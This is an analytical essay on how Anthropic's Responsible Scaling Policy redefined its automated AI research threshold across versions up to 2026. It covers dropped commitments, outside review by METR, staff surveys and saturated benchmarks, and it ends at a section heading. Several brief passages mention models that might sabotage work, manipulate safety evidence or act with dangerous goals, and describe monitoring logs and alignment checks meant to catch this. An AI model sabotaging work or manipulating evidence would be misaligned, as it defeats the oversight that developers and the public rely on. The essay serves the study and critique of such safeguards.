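Anthropic gave up the promise in two stages. In version 2.0, it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance for any level. It argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve each one. If a model passed an ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic still promised to add thresholds for ASL-4 and check the model against them, but it now had to do so before deploying the model rather than before training it further. Anthropic also warned that the new thresholds might not cover every risk.

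In version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it had decided "not to maintain" the commitment because capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so grouping them would add "unnecessary complexity". It committed instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade and to add any for which the new safeguards would be insufficient. It also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

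This reason has some merit, because AI research and weapons abilities need not advance together, and the mismatch between AI R&D-4 and ASL-3 shows how awkward it had become to use a single set of levels for both. But Anthropic could have kept the promise separately for each kind of risk, by committing to define the next threshold in a field before any model crossed the current one. It had just defined thresholds this way for both weapons and AI research, but it dropped the commitment to do so again.

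Anthropic drew wider criticism on 22 May 2025, 52 days after version 2.1 took effect, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model had reached the first weapons threshold, so it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, and so might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

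A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article but maintained that the original promise had also covered the warning sign evaluations, and that the current policy didn't contain them.

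Anthropic had published the next thresholds, including CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, before it released Opus 4, and it checked that the model did not need the ASL-4 Standard. The claim that Anthropic had not defined the next level was therefore wrong. But it had not set out the tests in the policy beforehand, and it had barely described the ASL-4 safeguards. These omissions did not break the rules in force in May 2025, because Anthropic had changed them in March.

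Lovely also objected to how Anthropic disclosed the change. On its updates page, Anthropic announced the new commitment without mentioning that it had dropped the old one. It stated this openly and gave the reason in the changelog at the end of the policy, where few people would look.

Other critics were less concerned about this promise than about Anthropic's other commitments. They argued that if the company can withdraw a commitment shortly before it becomes inconvenient, the policy is better understood as a statement of current intentions. The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, noting that the Board must approve changes. This requirement does constrain the process for changing the policy, but it doesn't limit which changes the company can make.

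The replacement promise first applied almost at once, when Anthropic upgraded to ASL-3 safeguards that May. Anthropic added no thresholds to the policy, and AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 stayed unchanged until version 3.0 replaced them in February 2026.

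## How did the 2026 versions redefine the threshold and what follows from it?

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains". The threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

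For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. It thinks current models are probably strongest there, and that the field is easier to assess than the others. It also argues that automated AI research could improve AI so quickly that the dangers in the other fields would soon follow.

### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold once Anthropic judged that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic had already measured AI R&D-5 this way. But Anthropic had dropped the thousandfold figure, and without it the definition could mean either that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive.

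In April, Anthropic chose the pace of capabilities as its measure of progress and rewrote the rest of the definition. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that probably relate to automated research. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept both criteria but made the one based on pace harder to meet.

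| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the research staff | Not mentioned | Enough by itself, at up to five times the cost | As in 3.1 |
| What has to double | The AI progress made in a year, if a model could cause this | The rate of progress in overall AI capabilities that Anthropic observes or expects | As in 3.1 |
| Baseline | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | That rate, and also the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations |
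| Role of automation | A model could cause the doubling | Plausibly a substantial part of the cause | As in 3.1 |
| If the trend continues | Not mentioned | It "could lead to even greater acceleration" | It "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

Anthropic presented the April revision as a clarification, but its changelog acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold. In version 3.0 the threshold depended on what a model could do, whereas version 3.1 also covers how fast the whole field or company is moving, so the threshold no longer has to be about a particular model. The baseline also changed. Outsiders can at least estimate how fast AI advanced between 2018 and 2024, but nobody can observe how fast it would be advancing now without AI's help.

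Under the replacement route, models count even if they cost several times as much as the people they replace, but they must be able to replace every one of those people, so a single missing skill would keep Anthropic below the threshold. A company that close to full automation would normally have doubled its pace of progress already. The route therefore matters most if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, holds progress back even when models can do all the research.

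### How fast is "double the rate of progress"?

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as a year that brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. In its example, computing power triples in a normal year and better algorithms make that computing power three times as effective, so effective compute rises 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold increase in one year.

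Most of the gap between the ninefold figure and the thousandfold increase of 2024 comes from what Anthropic counted. Its earlier 35-fold baseline included the informal factor of three for post-training work. Without that factor, the baseline would have been about 12-fold, and two years at that rate would have been about 138-fold. The ninefold figure is also an illustration, not a measurement of the current pace.

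The example also helps explain why doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to bring this about, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.) Faster work only partly translates into faster discovery, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, discovering improvements two to three times as fast takes roughly four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when people find them faster,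 so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's estimate is close to the roughly twelvefold boost that Anthropic's staff informally report from internal models.

On the same simple model, researchers who became twice as productive would improve algorithms about 1.4 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would then grow about 14-fold in a year instead of ninefold, which equals about 1.2 years of normal progress. Of the two readings of version 3.0, one might have set the threshold at a twofold increase in researchers' productivity, while the one Anthropic chose sets it nearer to tenfold.

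### The case that version 3.4 excludes

In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors, such as scarcer chips or harder problems, cancelled out the gain. Progress would then be much faster than it would have been without AI, but no faster than before.

Anthropic's numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly was ninefold a year, and every other condition is met.

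| Growth expected without AI's help | Actual growth | Twice the rate expected without AI? (versions 3.1 and 3.4) | Twice the fastest past rate? (version 3.4 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 81-fold | Yes | Yes |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | Yes | No |
| 5-fold | 25-fold | Yes | No |

The middle row is the case Anthropic had in mind. Without AI, growth would have fallen to threefold a year. AI doubles the pace, so two years of threefold growth happen in one. The resulting ninefold growth only matches the old record.

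Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown, there may be good reason to expect the pace to stay level, because the slowdown could keep cancelling what AI adds. This is reasonable if the danger is that AI will advance faster than people can assess it, since an unchanged overall pace leaves them as much time between models as before.

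But most of the protections that Anthropic attaches to the threshold guard against thieves, malicious employees and models with dangerous goals. These dangers depend mainly on how much research the models can do, rather than on the pace of progress. A model that doubles the pace of research at a company short of chips would be just as useful to a thief, and perhaps more so if the thief had plenty of chips. And if the slowdown came from a chip shortage that later ended, the acceleration it had hidden could appear quickly, and Anthropic would cross the threshold with little warning.

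The new wording also excludes more than the changelog describes. In the last row of the table, progress is almost one and a half times as fast as the previous record and AI is responsible, yet the threshold is not met. Anthropic's argument about a steady or slowing pace doesn't cover that case. Version 3.4 added a comparison and removed none, so its pace-based test can never be easier to meet than version 3.1's.

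Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the three definitions in less than five months support that. The comparison with past progress makes the threshold easier to apply, because Anthropic can check past progress in its own records. The other comparison still depends on what would have happened without AI assistance, which nobody can observe. The threshold also requires judging whether automation is "plausibly" a substantial cause and whether more acceleration "seems likely", which adds discretion.

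Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet in July and announced four months later that it had met the harder version. That announcement does not fit the suspicion that Anthropic changed the threshold because it was about to cross it, although the direction of the change does.

### The loss of the entry-level trigger

Version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher trigger, and the affirmative case it required. GovAI noted that Anthropic no longer commits to producing this case, although it now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety at the new threshold, and its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

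On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic dropped the threshold two weeks later, which was unfortunate timing. However, it had already promised sabotage risk reports for all later frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, partly to avoid relying on those judgements. The reports covered much of the same ground as an affirmative case.

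In most plausible futures, the change delays the policy's strongest response to automated research, because a model that can replace one junior employee would ordinarily arrive well before models that can replace the entire research staff or double the pace of progress. But models that did nine tenths of everyone's work might produce Cotra's tenfold speed-up without reaching AI R&D-4, and then only the new threshold would be met.

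The sabotage threshold in the same version can apply earlier, because it requires only that catastrophic sabotage be plausible. Readers may therefore get information about misaligned models sooner than under AI R&D-4, but stronger safeguards do not automatically follow.

Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections. AI R&D-4 had been an earlier threshold with a less demanding requirement. The remark is still in version 3.4, but Anthropic has not yet added such a threshold for AI research.

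### What Anthropic plans to do, and what it only recommends

For each threshold, Version 3 separately lists Anthropic's own plans and what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer would need to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

For automated research, Anthropic plans to:

- complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with the published constitution for its models;
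- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses) put together;
- report on all of this publicly, subject to outside review.

Anthropic introduces these items with "We will", but notes in a footnote that they summarise plans found elsewhere. Several come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". The company also started work before reaching the threshold. It had launched the security projects by April 2026, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the bug bounty goal on 6 October, about a month before it announced that it had crossed the threshold. It met that goal by building an automated system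 for finding weaknesses and comparing the results with those of bounties run between April and September.

Doing this work early is better than waiting for a trigger, but the threshold adds little pressure if Anthropic has already started or finished the plans attached to it. The bug bounty goal also concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it doesn't directly address the misuse of an automated AI researcher.

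The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue strongly that using its products or stealing its models would not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even someone backed by a leading state. This would probably take security at about Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, which GovAI describes as protection against theft by state-level attackers. The developer should also show that malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to do great harm, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Because AI may have produced much of the evidence by then, Anthropic wants developers to consider carefully whether the models have manipulated it.

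These recommendations go further than version 2.1, which had no protection specifically against insiders who misuse a model's research abilities. But Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally, so the kind of security that version 2.1 required at AI R&D-5 is now only recommended.

### Outside review

Anthropic promises an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it crosses the automated research threshold. Redactions are significant if they prevent readers of the public version from meaningfully judging whether to agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets that description.

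Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the full report except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements they have and whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic doesn't have to change its plans if they disagree.

Reviewers can't publish confidential information either, so the public may see their conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible reason.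 Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, though METR did disclose how much was missing.

The review requirement depends on a model crossing the threshold, but since version 3.1 a change in the overall pace can cross it too. In November 2026, as Zinner noted, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, one day after stating that its newest released model did not seem to meet it. It is unclear whether any existing model then counted as highly capable. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

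### When Anthropic would delay

An appendix to the policy contains the only commitments to delay, and they depend on competitors. Anthropic describes two situations in which it would hold back development and deployment as needed:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
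- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk.

If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

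This leaves out the situation that many people worry about most, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, as well as a race in which Anthropic can't tell how good the others' safeguards are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Since both commitments require strong or clear evidence, usually neither applies when Anthropic doesn't know. Both also depend on the definition of "highly capable", so when Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet in July, it narrowed the circumstances in which it must delay.

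Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. In version 3.1, it clarified that nothing in the policy prevents it from doing so. Anthropic already had that freedom, and the clarification doesn't oblige it to pause.

### The argument over version 3

In earlier versions, Anthropic made a much simpler promise. As GovAI recounts, the company publicly committed that it would neither train nor deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise had an exception for reckless competitors, but it was strict by default, and Anthropic would have had to justify relaxing it. Under version 3, Anthropic starts with weaker commitments and promises more only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful.

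Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do. If one company stops to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. When it introduced version 3.0, Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

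GovAI reports another argument, that companies should be more honest about crossing a threshold if there is no penalty for it. If crossing triggers very expensive measures or a pause, a company has a strong incentive not to admit it. The November announcement is some evidence for this argument, although it came in a share-offering document, where a company has other reasons to disclose risks. The argument also implies, uncomfortably, that the easiest thresholds to admit to crossing are those with few consequences.

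Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI were rather negative about the 2026 changes at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep its pause commitment and fall behind, keep it and rely on the exception, or drop it openly and add new measures, and they preferred the last option. They valued the Risk Reports, especially their coverage of internal models, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

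They still thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. A report that admits high risk while justifying deployment would not have the same effect. But they had already doubted Anthropic would really pause, so they were less troubled than other critics. Some critics said they had lost trust in the company because it had let people believe the old promise was firmer than it was. GovAI agreed that Anthropic had failed to correct that impression.

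The collective action argument is strongest for long pauses, which could make Anthropic lose its place at the frontier. It gives much less reason to drop commitments that take little time. Writing an affirmative case for a model that can replace a junior researcher would hardly have let a competitor take the lead. GovAI similarly suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or Board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability level.

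The argument also assumes that other developers would continue at about the same speed without Anthropic. Amodei concedes that leading the field also accelerates it. If that effect is large, a pause by Anthropic would slow the field more than the argument assumes, although competitors could still use the time to catch up.

Anthropic repeated its position in June 2026 when it called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company accepted that a pause by one developer would be easier to arrange, but thought it would mostly give the lead to those that continued. A useful pause would need several well-resourced developers to take part, and rules for what would start and end it and who would oversee it. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself.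 Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and said he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

GovAI argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it was doing in early 2026. Amodei answered that criticism directly in a November essay, where he proposed legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

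## How does Anthropic decide whether a model has crossed the threshold?

Anthropic has used three methods since 2023 to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. It first used scores on tests described in advance, then a written argument that the model had not crossed it. In 2026 it came to rely mostly on how its own staff used the models and how fast its research was progressing.

### From a test score to a written case

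Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic tested for the next level's abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. It could test in stages, starting with a simple test, such as a multiple-choice quiz, and running more demanding ones only if the model did well. Some tests had to take place in the middle of a training run, before the finishing work that makes a model useful, so Anthropic planned to fine-tune the partly trained model first. The sixfold buffer allowed training to continue in the meantime. Staff also had to make non-binding forecasts of each new model's abilities before training it.

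With this method, a model may fail a test only because the testers didn't find the right way to use it. Anthropic conceded that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. Under the policy, if a model already in use turned out to be able to pass a test it had failed, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious dangers.

Version 2.0 of the policy required Anthropic to treat a model as above the threshold unless the company could show otherwise. Before that, a model counted as below the threshold unless it passed the tests.

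The new procedure began with a quick check of whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. It was if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order full testing at any time. Anthropic then had to make a case with four parts:

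- **Threat models.** It had to map the most likely and most damaging ways the ability could lead to harm, and argue convincingly that it had not left out a large risk.
- **Tests.** These had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills. Anthropic also had to explain the results and check that a failure was the model's and not a fault in the test.
- **Elicitation.** This means getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic had to show that its researchers couldn't get useful enough results with the resources a realistic attacker would have, using versions of the model without safety training that might hide its abilities.
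- **Forecasts.** It had to estimate informally whether further training or better techniques would change the results before the next round.

Staff put all this into a Capability Report, ideally within about a month, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough. If a model was just below the threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

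The elicitation requirement suits weapons risks better than AI research. Anthropic allowed for later improvements in elicitation technique only if they were "widely accessible", which excluded confidential methods and large amounts of custom infrastructure. That limit makes sense for assessing what a thief or a customer could do with a model. But the AI research threshold concerned work at Anthropic, whose staff have both. A model could fail to do a junior researcher's job for an outsider and still do it inside the company.

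The new procedure was stricter in that doubt now counted against the model, which matters a great deal when tests are poor. But it also loosened two requirements: Anthropic could wait six months instead of three between rounds, and it no longer had to say in advance which result would make the case fail.

### The first year's shortfalls

When it introduced version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the old rules. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, and failed to design the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Testers had also not always used basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) or taking the best of several attempts (best-of-N).

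Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is obviously right for the three days. The missing techniques are more serious because they make a model look weaker than it is, which the tests were meant to avoid. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

Anthropic concluded from the year that it needed better tracking of compliance and more flexible rules. It argued that a rigid timetable can make tests worse. The three extra days had given its teams time to get better performance from the models, and it lengthened the testing interval to six months partly to avoid rushing. It also considered the replacement autonomy tasks better than the ones the policy named. These are decent arguments for letting the company improve a test, but they don't explain why it couldn't publish the improved test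 and its pass mark beforehand.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, took the opposite view of version 2.0 and cut Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. Its main objection was that Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, which would make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to them. This description is fair for autonomy but less fair for weapons, where the 2023 threshold was already a judgement about "substantially" increased risk. The buffer was also precise, but that was of little value because nobody could check whether Anthropic kept to it.

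A LessWrong commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* also objected that the new procedure left the decision to a chief executive with a huge incentive to deploy. A reply pointed out that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer only approve or reject a report arguing that the model is below the threshold. The reply is accurate, but the objection still applies because a chief executive has commercial reasons to approve the report.

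### The models outgrow the tests

Anthropic's tests for the AI research threshold were small engineering and research projects with measurable results. In one, the model had to make low-level code for AI chips run faster, and in another it had to speed up the training of a small language model. Others involved forecasting, training a simulated four-legged robot and writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. Anthropic set many of the cut-offs by estimating how long a human expert would need to get the same result.

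In May 2025, the checkpoint tests still gave some information about Claude Opus 4, which had passed the cut-off on one and was well short of it on the other. Anthropic also asked four of its researchers whether the model could already fully automate the work of a junior researcher in machine learning, and none thought it could. Four people is a tiny sample, but the survey was a supplement to the tests at the time.

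By November 2025, Anthropic was relying mainly on the survey. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the model sped up the training task about 16-fold, above the fourfold cut-off, and scored 0.604 on a second suite of research tasks, just above the 0.6 cut-off. Anthropic then surveyed 18 of its staff who used its coding tool heavily, and none of them thought the model could take over an entry-level research job. Their median estimate of the boost to their own productivity was about twofold, and the mean was above threefold.

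Anthropic had set the survey's cut-off at a majority of respondents, which is a strange choice. If eight of the 18 had said the model could replace a junior researcher, the result would have been under the cut-off, but most readers would have concluded that there was a good chance the model was over the threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests, meaning that the model scored too high for the tests to rule out that it had crossed the threshold. On the chip-code task, the model made the program 427 times faster. Anthropic had estimated that an expert would need 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model did this with an experimental set of tools that more than doubled the speed-up it achieved with the standard setup. The tools therefore made as much difference as a new model might, and Anthropic's own staff can build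 such tools.

Anthropic asked 16 staff whether better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic based its assessment of the model's ability primarily on these answers, and then based its judgement of the risk on that assessment.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming difficult and "more subjective than we would like". The policy called for strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the skills, and the tests could no longer provide it. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. With Opus 4, it had taken the precaution of treating the weapons threshold as crossed. It did not do the same for Opus 4.6 and AI R&D-4, although the only added requirement would have been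 to write an affirmative case.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Its more basic objection was that AI research could accelerate substantially before models could fully automate a researcher's job, so a check for full automation alone would miss that acceleration.

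### The 2026 models

Version 3.0 of the policy put less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the evaluation chapter in the Claude Mythos Preview card, the policy now emphasizes the overall level of risk more. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must discuss how the model affects the last Risk Report.

Mythos Preview was the first model to go through this procedure, and it saturated many of the remaining tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model places it below the threshold mainly because staff had used it extensively in their daily work and didn't find it close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic also surveyed 18 people again. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model an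 even chance of becoming one after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents.

It may well have been right, because people do misread survey questions. But the people who said no could have misread the question too, and following up only on the inconvenient answers can only move the result in one direction.

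Anthropic also began tracking its own version of the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. The index was better suited to a threshold about the pace of progress. It showed faster progress than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed the acceleration to causes other than AI's help with research.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about every model it released over the following months, though its reasons varied.

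| Model | Released in 2026 | Anthropic's conclusion on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Below the threshold; not close to replacing research staff |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | No advance on Anthropic's most capable model |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Well below human engineers |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | No advance on Anthropic's more capable models |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer | Threshold not crossed; research ability comparable to Mythos 5 |
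| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September | Well below human researchers and engineers; acceleration in line with earlier trends |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | Did not seem to meet the threshold |

Anthropic assessed two of these models by comparing them with stronger ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and the *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 both argue that the new model doesn't go beyond what stronger models can already do. This is sensible and saves a lot of repeated testing, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

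The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore mattered more than most, because Anthropic later assessed Opus 5 partly by comparing it with those two models. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and wrote much the same about Mythos 5.1 in September.

A model well below the level of a human engineer can't replace the whole research staff, so these conclusions are relevant to that route to the threshold. They are much weaker evidence about whether progress has doubled, which can happen while every model still needs people to direct it.

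### Not yet by a factor of two

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's models as of 15 July. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate in that version just below two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the overall figure exceeded two. METR, which saw the private report, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

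The public sentence wasn't false, since it matched Anthropic's best guess, but it made an uncertain estimate sound like a finding, and the uncertainty was what readers most needed to know. Under the burden of proof in version 2.0, Anthropic would have had to argue that 1.97 was far enough below 2, and it is hard to imagine that argument succeeding.

A small METR team separately assessed Anthropic's research over 11 weeks between August and October (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team examined internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and it was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this. It tentatively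 estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

That last detail gives some support to what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview in April. The acceleration may have begun for other reasons, and AI may have become the main cause only later.

The estimate of about twofold ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 for the comparison with March 2024 to October 2025. METR cautioned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

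Anthropic's position then changed within days. Early in November, it wrote in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model did not seem to meet the threshold. A day later, it declared that the threshold had been met.

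In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". The two statements can both be true, though the annoyance is understandable. The threshold in version 3.4 covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, and a company can move twice as fast without any one model being responsible. But the public can learn almost nothing from a statement about one model about whether the company has met the threshold, even though Anthropic had regularly reported on this in system cards.

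### What a staff survey can show

Asking the staff is reasonable because they know the job, use the models all day, and notice failures that no benchmark covers. If most of them said that a model could do a junior colleague's work, that would be strong evidence that the model was near AI R&D-4.

When nobody says so, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose Anthropic had picked its respondents at random and they had answered independently. With no positive answers, the largest share of all staff who might still say yes, at 95% confidence, would be:

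| Survey | People asked | Upper limit on the share who would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 15% |

For the larger surveys, sampling error is therefore tolerable. The bigger problem is that respondents could all be wrong in the same way, which surveying more people wouldn't fix. They share an employer, use similar tools, and have an interest in thinking their work is hard to automate. They may also have an interest in the company being able to release its model. Forecasting what better tools might do in three months is harder still, since nobody has seen those tools.

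The phrase "drop-in replacement" also invites people to look for one thing a junior colleague does that the model can't, and they will nearly always find one. It would be more useful to ask what fraction of last month's work the model could have done and how much supervision it would have needed. This would also detect the partial automation that METR thought Anthropic was missing.

### What a saturated benchmark can show

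A test with a cut-off is useful mainly when the model fails it. If any model that can do a junior researcher's job should pass easily, then a model that fails probably can't do the job. Passing is weaker evidence, because many models that can't do the job may also pass.

A made-up example shows how quickly a test can stop being informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a model is above the threshold, and that 99% of models above the threshold would pass the test.

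| Share of models below the threshold that pass | Chance the model is above it after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 10% | 2% |

In the last row the test is saturated, so a pass leaves the estimate at about 10%, where it started. A saturated benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic was right not to treat it as if it did. But it also can't support the claim that the model is below the threshold, which version 2.0 required Anthropic to prove.

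Harder tests help for a while, but they take time to build and models are improving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an outside study of public models by METR, also found that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

Nearly all the tests also have a clear measure of success, such as a faster program or a lower error, whereas much of a researcher's job is deciding which problem to work on and when to give up on it. Harder versions of the same tests would not fix this mismatch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning that it rewrote the proof so that a computer could check every step. That is an extraordinary result, but the model could use a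 computer to check whether it had succeeded. METR's twofold estimate has the same limit, because it comes largely from well-defined tasks.

### What a productivity gain can show

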